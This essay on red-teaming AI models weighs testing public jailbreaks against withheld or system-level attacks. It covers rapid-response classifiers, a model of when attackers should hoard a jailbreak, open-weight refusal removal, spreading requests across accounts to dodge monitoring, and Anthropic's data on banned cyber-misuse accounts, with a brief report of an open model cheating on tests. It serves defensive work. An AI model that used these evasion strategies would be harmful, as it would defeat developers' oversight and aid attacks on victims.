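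Attackers move quickly when they want a vulnerability. Of the vulnerabilities they exploit, they use 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days, according to CISA. These figures are consistent with the slow attackers in the Symantec data, because a vulnerability counts as exploited as soon as a few attackers use it, even if most keep using old exploits for years. A red team should therefore test a promising new jailbreak within days of its appearance and continue to check the old ones.

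All these figures come from visible attacks, so they are limited evidence about unseen ones. Most of the sensors that Jacobs and colleagues relied on recognise attacks by known signatures, so they miss any attack for which nobody has written a signature. The US standards agency NIST warns in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) that lists of known exploited vulnerabilities may be incomplete. It has proposed a metric whose uses would include checking how complete those lists are (Help Net Security, *NIST proposes new metric to gauge exploited vulnerabilities*, 2025). Attackers may therefore be using more than the 6% of vulnerabilities they appear to use.

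### A known attack gives a clear result

A red team can quickly test whether a known jailbreak works, though it may need several tries because models can answer the same request differently. After a fix, the team can run the same test again and measure the improvement.

A failed search for a hypothesised attack is much harder to interpret than a failed replay of a known jailbreak. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain weakness. If the team's test would find the weakness half the time, a failed search lowers that estimate to 18%. If the test would find it only one time in ten, the estimate falls only to 28%, and another 200 hours of searching could lower it just as little. If a replay would find the weakness 95% of the time, a failed replay lowers the original 30% estimate to 2%.

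Some public jailbreaks are not worth trying on every model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may not understand some kinds of encoded message, so testing it with attacks that rely on them would waste time. A team can rule out such jailbreaks quickly, which it could not do with a vague worry about foreign spies.

### Rapid response

The case for anchoring on visible jailbreaks is stronger if developers can learn from one example how to block many others. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Rapid Response*. They proposed that developers stop trying to build a model that nobody can jailbreak and focus on spotting new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly.

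Their method starts with a successful jailbreak that the developer has observed. In a step the researchers call proliferation, a language model writes many imitations of it, each aimed at a different harmful request. The developer then trains a classifier on the imitations and harmless conversations to screen requests before they reach the main model.

The experiment covered six published jailbreak strategies, ranging from encoded requests to conversations that approach a forbidden topic gradually. The researchers ran them against three models, including GPT-4o, each with a classifier in front of it. For each strategy, they gave the defence a few successful attacks and generated 1,000 imitations. They then tested the defence on new attacks of the same type and on unseen variants, to simulate attackers adjusting their methods.

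The researchers compared five defences, and retraining the classifier worked best. After seeing one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of attacks of the same type by 99.6% and that of the altered versions by 93.6%, while refusing only slightly more harmless requests than before. The imitations made much of the difference. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the imitations.

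These results come from 2024 models and altered attacks the researchers designed themselves. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew how the defence worked might find ways around it. The same caveat applies to the weekly retraining that Piet and colleagues tested a year later, because their simulated attackers did not adapt.

Rapid response also works only after the developer has noticed a jailbreak. The experiment assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it, which is not always easy. The altered attacks were all versions of the six known strategies, so the experiment did not test rapid response against a strategy that nobody has reported.

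Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail if a single answer could cause great harm, because blocking the next attempt comes too late. The method suits misuse that takes many exchanges or causes little harm each time, because the developer then has a chance to step in. It also works better if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use strategies similar to those of malicious actors. But the similarity of their strategies is the point in dispute, so rapid response cannot settle it.

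The easier visible jailbreaks are to reproduce and fix, the fewer hours they need. If software can replay them and generate the variations, the red team might cover them in 100 of its 1,000 hours. The team could then give visible jailbreaks priority without spending most of its time on them.

### Frequent attacks and harmful ones

Most of the evidence that attackers economise is about mass attackers. Allodi and colleagues distinguish these from highly specialised groups that pick a few valuable targets and tailor the whole attack to them. Such groups account for only a small fraction of attacks, so they barely affect the totals. Allodi and Massacci explained in an earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), that a general model of targeted attackers is hard to build because nobody can predict their motives and there is little or no data to check the model against.

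EPSS has a similar gap, since it estimates how likely an attack is but not how much damage the attack would do (*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 2025). A company can fill the gap by considering what each of its computers is used for. An AI developer likewise has to judge how much damage a jailbreak could do, and its frequency can be a very misleading guide.

Suppose that 990 people misuse a model with public jailbreaks and cause one unit of harm each, while 10 experts use their own methods and cause 500 units each. Public jailbreaks then account for 99% of the misuse but only 17% of the harm. A red team that anchored on them would cover the methods of almost every attacker but miss those that cause most of the harm.

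The best reply is that experts also have deadlines and limited budgets, so an expert who can get what she needs with a jailbreak from a forum has little reason to build her own. Bullwinkel and colleagues quote a computer security saying that "real hackers don't break in, they log in". Allodi and colleagues mention game-theoretic work suggesting that targeted attackers, too, may do best by renewing their methods only periodically. If eight of the ten experts in the example used public jailbreaks, those jailbreaks would account for 83% of the harm.

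The reply is strong when public jailbreaks still work, because a developer that leaves them working gives experts a ready-made tool. The developer should block them before worrying about more sophisticated attacks. But blocking them prevents the eight experts' harm only if the experts then give up. An expert who wants to save effort will move on to the next easiest method that works, which may be a jailbreak she has to develop herself or a different company's model.

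In the work-averse model, attackers adopt a new exploit sooner when it is easier to build or when each success is worth more. A capable malicious actor has the skill to build one easily and may value a single success very highly, so under this model she has a reason to develop new exploits even though ordinary criminals tend to avoid the work. She may also take the risk of detection into account, and a famous jailbreak is more likely to get her account banned than one that nobody has seen.

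If attackers follow the principle of least effort, nearly all of them, experts included, will use public jailbreaks while those still work. Once the developer blocks them, casual users may give up, leaving those with enough skill or motivation to find something else.

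## The case that capable attackers keep their best methods hidden

An expert who has created her own jailbreak has to decide when to use it. If she uses it today, the model's developer may notice and block it, but if she saves it for a year, she may be able to use it on a much more capable model.

A 2026 blog post, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, sets out the argument for saving a good jailbreak. Each use makes the developer more likely to discover and block it, while models become more useful to criminals as they improve. The post's example is cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's Claude Mythos is clearly more useful than GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early days of ChatGPT. Someone whose jailbreak is likely to keep working on later models can therefore gain by holding it back. If many capable people do this, the attacks that developers see today are weaker than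 the ones they will eventually face, and their safeguards look better than they are.

The author also suspects that many skilled groups have not started jailbreaking because models are still too weak for their purposes. The developer's folder contains none of these groups' methods, even though they have nothing to hide yet.

### When waiting pays

The post includes a simple model of an attacker who has a jailbreak that works today and is deciding whether to wait Δ months before using it. The probability that it will still work then is 2^(−Δ/h), where h is its half-life in months. It might stop working because the developer improves its classifiers, someone else finds and reports it, or newer models aren't vulnerable to it.

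The value of a working jailbreak rises in the meantime. As a measure of progress, the author uses a figure from METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of the tasks AI models can complete. That length doubles about every 4.3 months, and the model calls this doubling time τ. Each doubling adds one unit of value, so a jailbreak that would earn $100 today would earn $200 after 4.3 months and $300 after 8.6. The expected value of waiting is the probability that the jailbreak works multiplied by what it is then worth:

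U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

To find the best date, compare what another month of waiting adds with what it costs. After Δ months, the value is growing at a proportional rate of 1/(τ + Δ) a month. This rate falls over time, because each new unit is smaller relative to the total. The chance that the jailbreak works shrinks at a constant rate of (ln 2)/h a month, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The attacker should wait until the two rates are equal:

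1/(τ + Δ) = (ln 2)/h.

Solving for Δ, and ruling out negative waits, gives

Δ* = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ).

The term h/ln 2 is the average lifetime of a jailbreak with half-life h. So the attacker should wait for the average lifetime minus one doubling time, or use the jailbreak at once if its average lifetime is shorter than one doubling time. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is longer than about 3 months.

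| Half-life | Best wait | Chance it still works then | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 months | 1.5 months | 78% | 1.04 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.90 |

Waiting to use a jailbreak brings only modest gains unless the jailbreak is very durable. If its half-life is six months, an attacker who waits for the best date earns 22% more on average but has a 40% chance of earning nothing. A criminal who needs a steady income might well refuse that gamble, while a government agency with dozens of methods in reserve could accept it more easily.

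### How misuse value grows

The author acknowledges that value may not grow in a straight line. Suppose that it doubles whenever the models' task length doubles. The expected value is then

U(Δ) = 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h),

which rises forever if h is greater than τ and falls from the start if h is smaller. An attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of six months would always do better on average by waiting another month, so she would never use it. After two years, her expected value would be three times what it was at the start, although only one in 16 such jailbreaks would still work. Something outside the model has to end the wait, such as an urgent operation or a boss who wants results.

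In this version, the half-life must also be longer before any waiting is worthwhile (4.3 months instead of 3). Value doubles after 4.3 months in both versions, but it rises faster at first in the linear one.

An attacker has no reason to keep saving a jailbreak once more capable models would no longer make it more valuable. A scammer who needs fluent messages gains little from a model that can also do a week's programming, so he has little reason to wait. Someone who wants a model to carry out most of a complicated break-in has more to gain from the next generation. The argument for withholding is therefore much stronger for difficult, high-value misuse than for routine fraud.

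### Impatience and rivals

The basic model leaves out impatience. It also covers rivals only as one more reason for a jailbreak to stop working, although a rival who knows the method can shorten its life considerably. Both can be included by treating each pressure as having its own half-life and adding the reciprocals:

1/h(effective) = 1/h(jailbreak) + 1/h(impatience) + 1/h(rival).

The next table starts with a jailbreak that has a half-life of 12 months. The impatient attacker values a payoff half as much if it comes a year later. The rival has a 50% chance of using and exposing the method within any six-month period.

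| Added pressure | Effective half-life | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 13 months |
| Impatience | 6 months | 4.4 months |
| Rival | 4 months | 1.5 months |
| Impatience and rival | 3 months | About a day |

These rates are invented, but they show how easily the reason for a long wait can disappear. Rivals may also reason the same way about each other, which gives each a motive to move first. Withholding is most plausible for a patient group that believes nobody else has its method.

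### Whether one use gives the method away

The model assumes that an attacker can use a jailbreak only once, but she can use it again later if the developer doesn't notice the first use.

Suppose the first use has a probability q of exposing the method. Using it now earns 1 unit and leaves a 1 − q chance of collecting the later payoff, which we can call U*. Waiting earns only U*. Waiting is therefore better only if

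q > 1/U*.

For the jailbreak with a six-month half-life, U* is 1.22, so waiting makes sense only if one use has at least an 82% chance of exposing it. For the 12-month jailbreak, the threshold is 53%. An attacker who expects monitoring to miss her has no reason to wait, but her attack stays as invisible to the developer as if she had. Capable attackers could therefore already be using the methods they hide.

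The author assumes that developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering an attack, but concedes that this may be false for some models. New models are sometimes vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. An attacker who doesn't expect developers to respond loses nothing by attacking immediately.

If a developer patches jailbreaks quickly, an attacker has good reason to save one for the few queries that matter most. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches vulnerabilities every 24 hours, so someone who finds a universal jailbreak might benefit from only a few queries before it stops working. The 24-hour figure is an assumption, not a measured patch time.

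A developer that reacts only to attacks it has seen may therefore encourage attackers to hide the rest. It can counter this by making unused jailbreaks stop working sooner, for example by retraining its classifiers against whole classes of attack, including ones its red team has only hypothesised.

### How long jailbreaks last

The answer largely depends on the half-life of unpublished jailbreaks, which nobody seems to have measured. There is little evidence even for published ones. Piet and colleagues point out that most jailbreak datasets lack the timestamps that would show how attacks change over time.

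Shen and colleagues tested the jailbreaks they had collected on versions of GPT-3.5 from 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023. Prompts from the major online communities worked about as well on the June version as on the March one but were no longer effective on the November version. With these prompts attached, the November version refused even to answer 1 + 1. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. Three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

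So these popular prompts survived for at least three and a half months but less than about eight. If their half-life was in that range, the best wait under the basic model would be between about three weeks and seven months. An unpublished prompt might last longer, because the developer would have no copy of it to train against. But these figures come from 2023 AI models, and developers now have much better classifiers.

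*JailbreakRadar* (2024) tested various attack methods on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. Most methods became less effective on GPT-3.5 after an update in mid-February, but a few automated ones remained relatively stable. Results on GPT-4 changed less. The stable methods write new prompts instead of relying on fixed wording, so blocking one prompt doesn't necessarily stop the next. A good procedure for producing jailbreaks may therefore stay useful to a capable attacker far longer than any one jailbreak.

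Safeguards have also become harder to break. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, though testers still broke every system. The improvement in safeguards suggests that a stored jailbreak can easily become obsolete, which gives attackers a reason to use it soon.

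However, stronger safeguards also make a jailbreak harder to replace. An expert who can build another in seven hours has little reason to hoard, because she loses only a day's work if one is exposed, but she would lose much more if a replacement took months. Testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which suggests that the broadest kind now takes that long to replace, at least for that model. Better safeguards could therefore encourage or discourage hoarding, depending on whether they do more to make jailbreaks harder to replace or to shorten their half-life.

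A developer could estimate part of the half-life of unpublished jailbreaks by taking some that its red team found, leaving them out of the training data for an internal copy of its next model, and counting how many still work. This would measure how often general improvements stop jailbreaks from working, but not how often outsiders rediscover them.

### Hidden stockpiles in software security

The best evidence that skilled people keep attacks secret for years comes from software. A zero-day is a software vulnerability with no publicly released fix. For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private research group they call BUSBY. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and more than half of the underlying vulnerabilities were still not publicly known in March 2016.

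On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. Ablon and Bogart looked for features that predicted a long life, such as platform or vulnerability type, and found none that were statistically significant. Only 127 exploits had the data needed for this analysis, so it could have missed real differences.

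With an average lifetime of 6.9 years, the timing model gives a best wait of about six and a half years. There is no good reason to expect a jailbreak to last that long, but the figure shows how much the best wait depends on whether jailbreaks age like software exploits.

The RAND study also found that outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the group's stockpile in a typical year, 0.87% over 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private researchers may look for different vulnerabilities and use different techniques from people who publish. If the same is true of jailbreaks, a developer could collect public ones for a year and learn of very few that skilled attackers hold.

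Herr, Schneier and Morris (*Taking Stock*, 2017) estimated higher rates of rediscovery from public and company records. They examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many a second party had independently reported.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported again by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
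| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The true rediscovery rates are probably higher, because people have little reason to report a vulnerability once a fix is public. OpenSSL's records, for example, credit only one finder of the Heartbleed vulnerability, although two groups found it within days of each other. But an earlier version of the paper overstated the Chrome rate, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's own testing software had generated.

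Herr and colleagues dispute the RAND estimate because its dataset is small and private. But they count how often people who report vulnerabilities find the same ones, while Ablon and Bogart, in the RAND study, count how often the public finds vulnerabilities that a secretive group already has. The second is closer to what a red team needs to know, so RAND's lower figure may be the better guide, despite the weaker data.

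Of five serious vulnerabilities in a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, someone had already discovered and patched one. Herr and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this 20% rate, because nobody outside the agency knows how large the full stockpile was. The most serious vulnerabilities may be the hardest to rediscover. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties, told Herr's team that researchers reported 16.9% of its top-severity vulnerabilities more than once, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

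None of this shows that the owners were waiting for the best moment. One exploit developer told Ablon and Bogart that about half of its exploits went unused because it could not predict what customers would ask for. Some buyers limit how many vulnerabilities they hold for each system and pay the developer to keep others in reserve. A group might store jailbreaks for equally ordinary reasons.

### Where jailbreaks differ from software exploits

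An undisclosed jailbreak, like a zero-day, loses value when the developer learns of it. It can also stop working by accident. In the RAND data, programmers revising code removed 21 vulnerabilities from the latest version of the software, with no sign that anyone had noticed a security problem. A new model could eliminate a jailbreak in the same way.

This probably happens much more often to jailbreaks. Old code can remain in a program for years, whereas AI companies replace their leading models every few months. The developer of a hosted model also has a record of every attempt to jailbreak it, while software vendors usually can't see what happens on a customer's machine.

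The attacker therefore has trouble even checking whether a saved jailbreak works on a new model. She has to try it, and the attempt goes into the logs. If she doesn't try it, she may plan an operation around a jailbreak that stopped working months ago. By contrast, someone with a software exploit can buy or download the new version and test it in private.

She can experiment privately on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Davies found them about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Nobody can patch a downloaded copy, so the timing problem disappears, but the copy doesn't improve either. Her findings may or may not transfer to the best hosted models.

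A software patch can remove a specific error completely, but blocking a jailbreak is a matter of degree, which favours the attacker. In the rapid-response experiment, the best defence stopped most, but not all, altered versions of known attacks. An attacker whose saved prompt has stopped working may be able to get it working again with small changes, so the underlying method could survive several apparent fixes.

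The software figures are a poor basis for estimating how long a jailbreak will last. They are better evidence that well-funded groups will privately stockpile attacks if the attacks last long enough to be worth keeping. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* calls it "reasonably likely" that some of these groups are already doing so with jailbreaks, but documents no case.

### Skilled groups that have not started

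Capable attackers may not have started using jailbreaks yet, because their own security tools work better than today's models. This explanation needs fewer assumptions than withholding, which requires an attacker to have a jailbreak that will keep working and to time its use well.

Suppose a group's existing methods are worth 5 units, while a jailbroken model is worth 1 unit now and gains another every 4.3 months. The model would match the group's own methods after four such gains, or about 17 months. Until then, the group would leave no trace in the developer's logs. As models improve, such groups would become more confident that looking for jailbreaks was worth the effort, and they might build up a collection of them.

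In software security, the most skilled people are few and mostly work out of public view. Ablon and Bogart give estimates of 300 to 3,000 top-tier exploit researchers, most of whom find exploits for private use or for sale to governments and defence contractors. At least ten times as many people look for simpler vulnerabilities. The estimates are from 2017 and concern a different skill, but they suggest that a few newcomers could change the quality of attacks on AI models without much changing the number of attacks.

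Late entrants have no past attacks to study, but a red team can prepare for them by hiring people with the same expertise and giving those hires the time and tools a serious group would have.

Late entry and withholding would both produce a burst of strong, unfamiliar attacks after a large jump in model capability. A developer could help tell them apart by running the new attacks on its older models. An attack that fails on all of them is unlikely to have been withheld. One that works on a model from a year earlier may have been, although its inventor could also have discovered it recently.

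## The case for testing the whole system instead of prompts

People who favour visible jailbreaks and people who favour hypothesised attacks mostly disagree about which prompts a red team should try. The third position is that a red team should test everything that stands between an attacker and the harm she intends, because she may not need a jailbreak prompt. She can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, divide her project into requests that look harmless, or use another person's account.

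The security company Blue41 argues that attackers will prefer to modify an open model, because they only have to do it once, whereas they would have to keep adapting their prompts to a closed one. Blue41 gives no data on what attackers do, but the work-averse model would predict the same preference.

### The roadmap for system-level testing

Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) make a detailed case for testing the whole system in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. They distinguish a model from a product, which is an application built on the model, and from a system, which also includes the monitoring, staff, users and surroundings.

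They want red teams to start from a particular product's safety rules. A writing assistant for novelists may reasonably produce scenes that a maths tutor for children should refuse, so a general test for "harmful" content can't show whether either product has failed. The rules should be concrete enough that testers know what counts as a breach. Testers should also look for harms that the rules leave out, since a product with lax rules would otherwise pass easily.

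The attackers in a test should have the same powers and limits as real ones. Some attacks on hosted models rely on unlimited queries, although the developer could patch the model or ban the account partway through. Someone who has downloaded a model, by contrast, can retrain it, and a little retraining is generally enough to break its safeguards. Testing such a model only with clever prompts therefore misses the easiest method of attack.

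Wang and colleagues also want tests to count the developer's power to detect and ban people. Like rapid response, this works best against misuse that takes many exchanges. If monitoring flags each harmful exchange with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that a user completes n exchanges unnoticed is

(1 − d)^n.

A monitor that flags only 5% of harmful exchanges would look nearly worthless in a test of single prompts. But someone who needs 50 such exchanges has less than an 8% chance of completing them without alerting the developer.

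The ban has to keep her out, though. If she can open a new account each time and carry on, she will lose only two or three accounts on average over the 50 exchanges. The paper therefore calls for research on detecting people who run many accounts and on verifying users' identities. The flags may not be independent either, because a disguise that gets one exchange past the monitor may work for all 50. So red teams should attack the monitor itself by trying to complete a harmful task without setting it off.

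Red teams should also test the layers of defense both separately and together. Suppose refusal training and a classifier each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of harmful requests get past both, but if they miss the same requests, 10% get through and the classifier blocks nothing that refusal training missed.

This is a position paper with no experiments of its own. It cites studies showing that models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to longer conversations. It also cites a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which ignored how people would use the model. This is good evidence that existing tests leave a lot out, but it doesn't show that system-level tests find more serious weaknesses per hour. The paper also argues for bans, which would prevent much of the harm if a small share of users made a large share of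 the harmful requests, but it has no figures on whether they do.

Developers already accept part of the argument. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* lists access controls, monitoring and end-to-end red teaming by outside specialists among OpenAI's planned defences.

### Removing an open model's refusals

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on her own computers avoids all of a closed model's safeguards. The open model's developer can do little to stop her either. According to the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access to the model, and people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

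*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test of this route. Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and weakened its refusals while keeping most of its normal performance. A public jailbreak collection would not contain this attack, because the attacker changes the model and can then ask for what she wants in plain words.

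Prompt tests can give a misleading picture of an open model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the previous version of the model 30 openly malicious cyber requests, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when the testers gave it ten tasks that required building a working exploit over many steps. A red team that relied on public jailbreaks might have called the model fairly robust, even though an attacker who wanted an exploit would not have needed any of them. CAISI treats its prompt results as only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

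A developer can test this route before it releases an open model. In 2025, OpenAI retrained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model performed worse than o3, one of the company's closed models at the time, according to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*.

### Spreading out requests and borrowing accounts

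An attacker who stays with the closed model can divide a harmful project into pieces that each look like ordinary work and send them over several weeks. Refusal training and classifiers have little evidence to act on if they assess each request separately. Monitoring that covers a user's whole history is the layer most likely to stop her. Public collections would rarely contain such an attack, since none of its messages looks like a jailbreak.

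An attacker can get past identity checks and other access controls by using someone else's account, perhaps with a stolen access key, as in some documented cases. The attacker's requests still have to pass refusal training and classifiers, and monitoring may detect a sudden change in how the account behaves. But if the account is banned, the ban affects its owner, and the attacker can switch to another account. Jailbreak collections record what people typed, not whose account they used, so this route would be missing from them too.

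Some accounts are more useful to an attacker than others. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI was preparing a trusted access programme for qualifying users in late 2025. If such a programme relaxes the safeguards for approved users, an attacker who steals one of their accounts might not need to find a jailbreak.

### How far open models trail

Jailbreaking a closed model helps an attacker only to the extent that the model can do more than the best open one. Several groups have estimated this gap in capability in months by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open one.

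The research organisation Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. AISI used 70 short cyber tasks and several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models on its own selection of tests. Barry assessed the newer GLM-5.3 with a cyber version of Epoch's index in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports another estimate, from the firm Lyptus Research.

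| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | April 2026 | Cyber | About 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months, from release dates |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months, from release dates |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

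It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag has fallen since it measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but Epoch's general estimate has risen slightly from about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The newsletter Interconnects points out that Epoch and CAISI test models in simple standard set-ups, without the coding tools they were trained to use. An attacker with better tools might find a different gap.

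### When an open model is good enough

Attackers have no need to jailbreak a closed model if an open one can already do the same work. Kumari reports that on a benchmark of flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the open model GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic, which ran the comparison, has a commercial interest in warnings about open models. But Epoch's researchers also found GLM-5.3 useful for building exploits. It turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

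Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

A model that agrees to help with a longer attack may still fail to complete it. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios with several dependent stages. The model refused none of them but completed only three, which was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, helped with attacks just as readily in a joint British and American test but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

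The best closed models can now do much more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GLM-5.3 is roughly level with closed models from early 2026, so it would probably fail too.

Someone who wants this ability now would have to get it from a closed model. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and a jailbreak that did the same could be very valuable to that person. Its value is uncertain because the range had no human defenders and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

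A four-month lag can mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An attacker who can wait half a year may get the same ability from an open model without any jailbreak. But AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

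Open models also weaken the case for saving a jailbreak. In the basic timing model from *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a jailbroken model is worth 1 + Δ/τ after Δ months, where τ is 4.3 months. An open model that trails it by L months is worth 1 + (Δ − L)/τ. The jailbreak adds only the difference, L/τ, which is about 0.9 units for a four-month lag and does not grow over time. The attacker therefore gains nothing by waiting and risks the jailbreak no longer working. If value doubles every 4.3 months instead of rising linearly, the difference does grow, and she may still have a reason to wait.

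These estimates provide little information about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, but did not check whether the answers were accurate.

### The cost of realistic tests

System tests take a lot of work to set up. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that testing AI agents takes a huge engineering effort, since the team may have to build websites, virtual machines and simulated network traffic. Long conversations also take more time to construct than single prompts.

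Zero Energy tests a model's abilities rather than a developer's safeguards, but it shows how hard it is to build a realistic environment. The institute built it with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, but a misconfigured router still let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Running the test was cheap by comparison, at a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

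The results are also hard to compare. CAISI can run the same 30 requests and 30 jailbreaks on every new model, but a test of monitoring depends on one company's staff, thresholds and customers, so a good result at one developer is weak evidence about another. Prompt tests have a milder version of this problem. Wang and colleagues give the example of a team that finds one jailbreak that works, stops and reports a 100% failure rate. If the team had also tried 99 that didn't work, it would have reported 1% for the same model.

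### Why blocking prompts still matters

When a single answer could cause great harm, banning the user afterward is too late, so the developer has to block the request itself. Resistance to jailbreaks also makes every way of misusing the developer's own model harder. Someone with a stolen account still has to get requests past the refusals and classifiers, and someone who spreads out their requests may be unable to disguise one essential step.

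The option of using an open-weight model limits how much a closed model's developer can delay an attacker. An attacker might be able to do her project with an open model, but need 40 extra hours to make up for its weaknesses. If a jailbreak of the closed model takes 10 hours to find, she will look for one. Better safeguards that raise this to 40 hours delay her by 30 hours. Raising it to 400 hours delays her no further, because she switches to the open model. But if only the closed model can do the job, she has to spend all 400 hours or give up. Prompt-level defences are therefore most valuable for the abilities that open models still lack.

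## How documented malicious users got past safeguards

The three positions lead to different predictions about real offenders. If attackers avoid unnecessary work, as in the case for testing visible jailbreaks, most of the people developers catch should be using tricks from public forums. If capable attackers hide their best methods, the most dangerous offenders should either use techniques that haven't appeared on any forum or go undetected. If the whole system matters more than prompts, many offenders should have succeeded without a jailbreak.

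AI companies publish accounts of some of the misuse they detect, which allows a rough test of these predictions. Anthropic published two long ones in 2026. The first counts what hundreds of banned users did, and the second describes several dozen individual operations.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. From a larger number of banned accounts, they chose those for which they knew enough to match the user's actions to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques.

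Each account has a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. These parts are added because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware with Claude but had no known victim, and Anthropic wants to notice such a person early. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is rather than how likely the attack is to succeed.

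The share of the accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Offenders may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Most of the offenders used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832, 560 used it to develop malware, and only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

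Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Because skill is part of the score, the researchers removed it and compared it with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. A red team that imagined only elite hackers when hypothesising attacks would overlook many dangerous users.

The true link between skill and harm may be stronger, because the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught. If the skilled people who do the most harm are also the best at hiding, they are missing from the data, which makes skilled people look less dangerous than they are.

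Guru and colleagues also write that the highest-risk actors "are not always the loudest or the most prolific". Their main example is a group whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had the maximum score of 100 and had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 of the catalogued techniques, more than the median account's 16 but fewer than several low-risk accounts used. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out a long chain of attack steps by itself.

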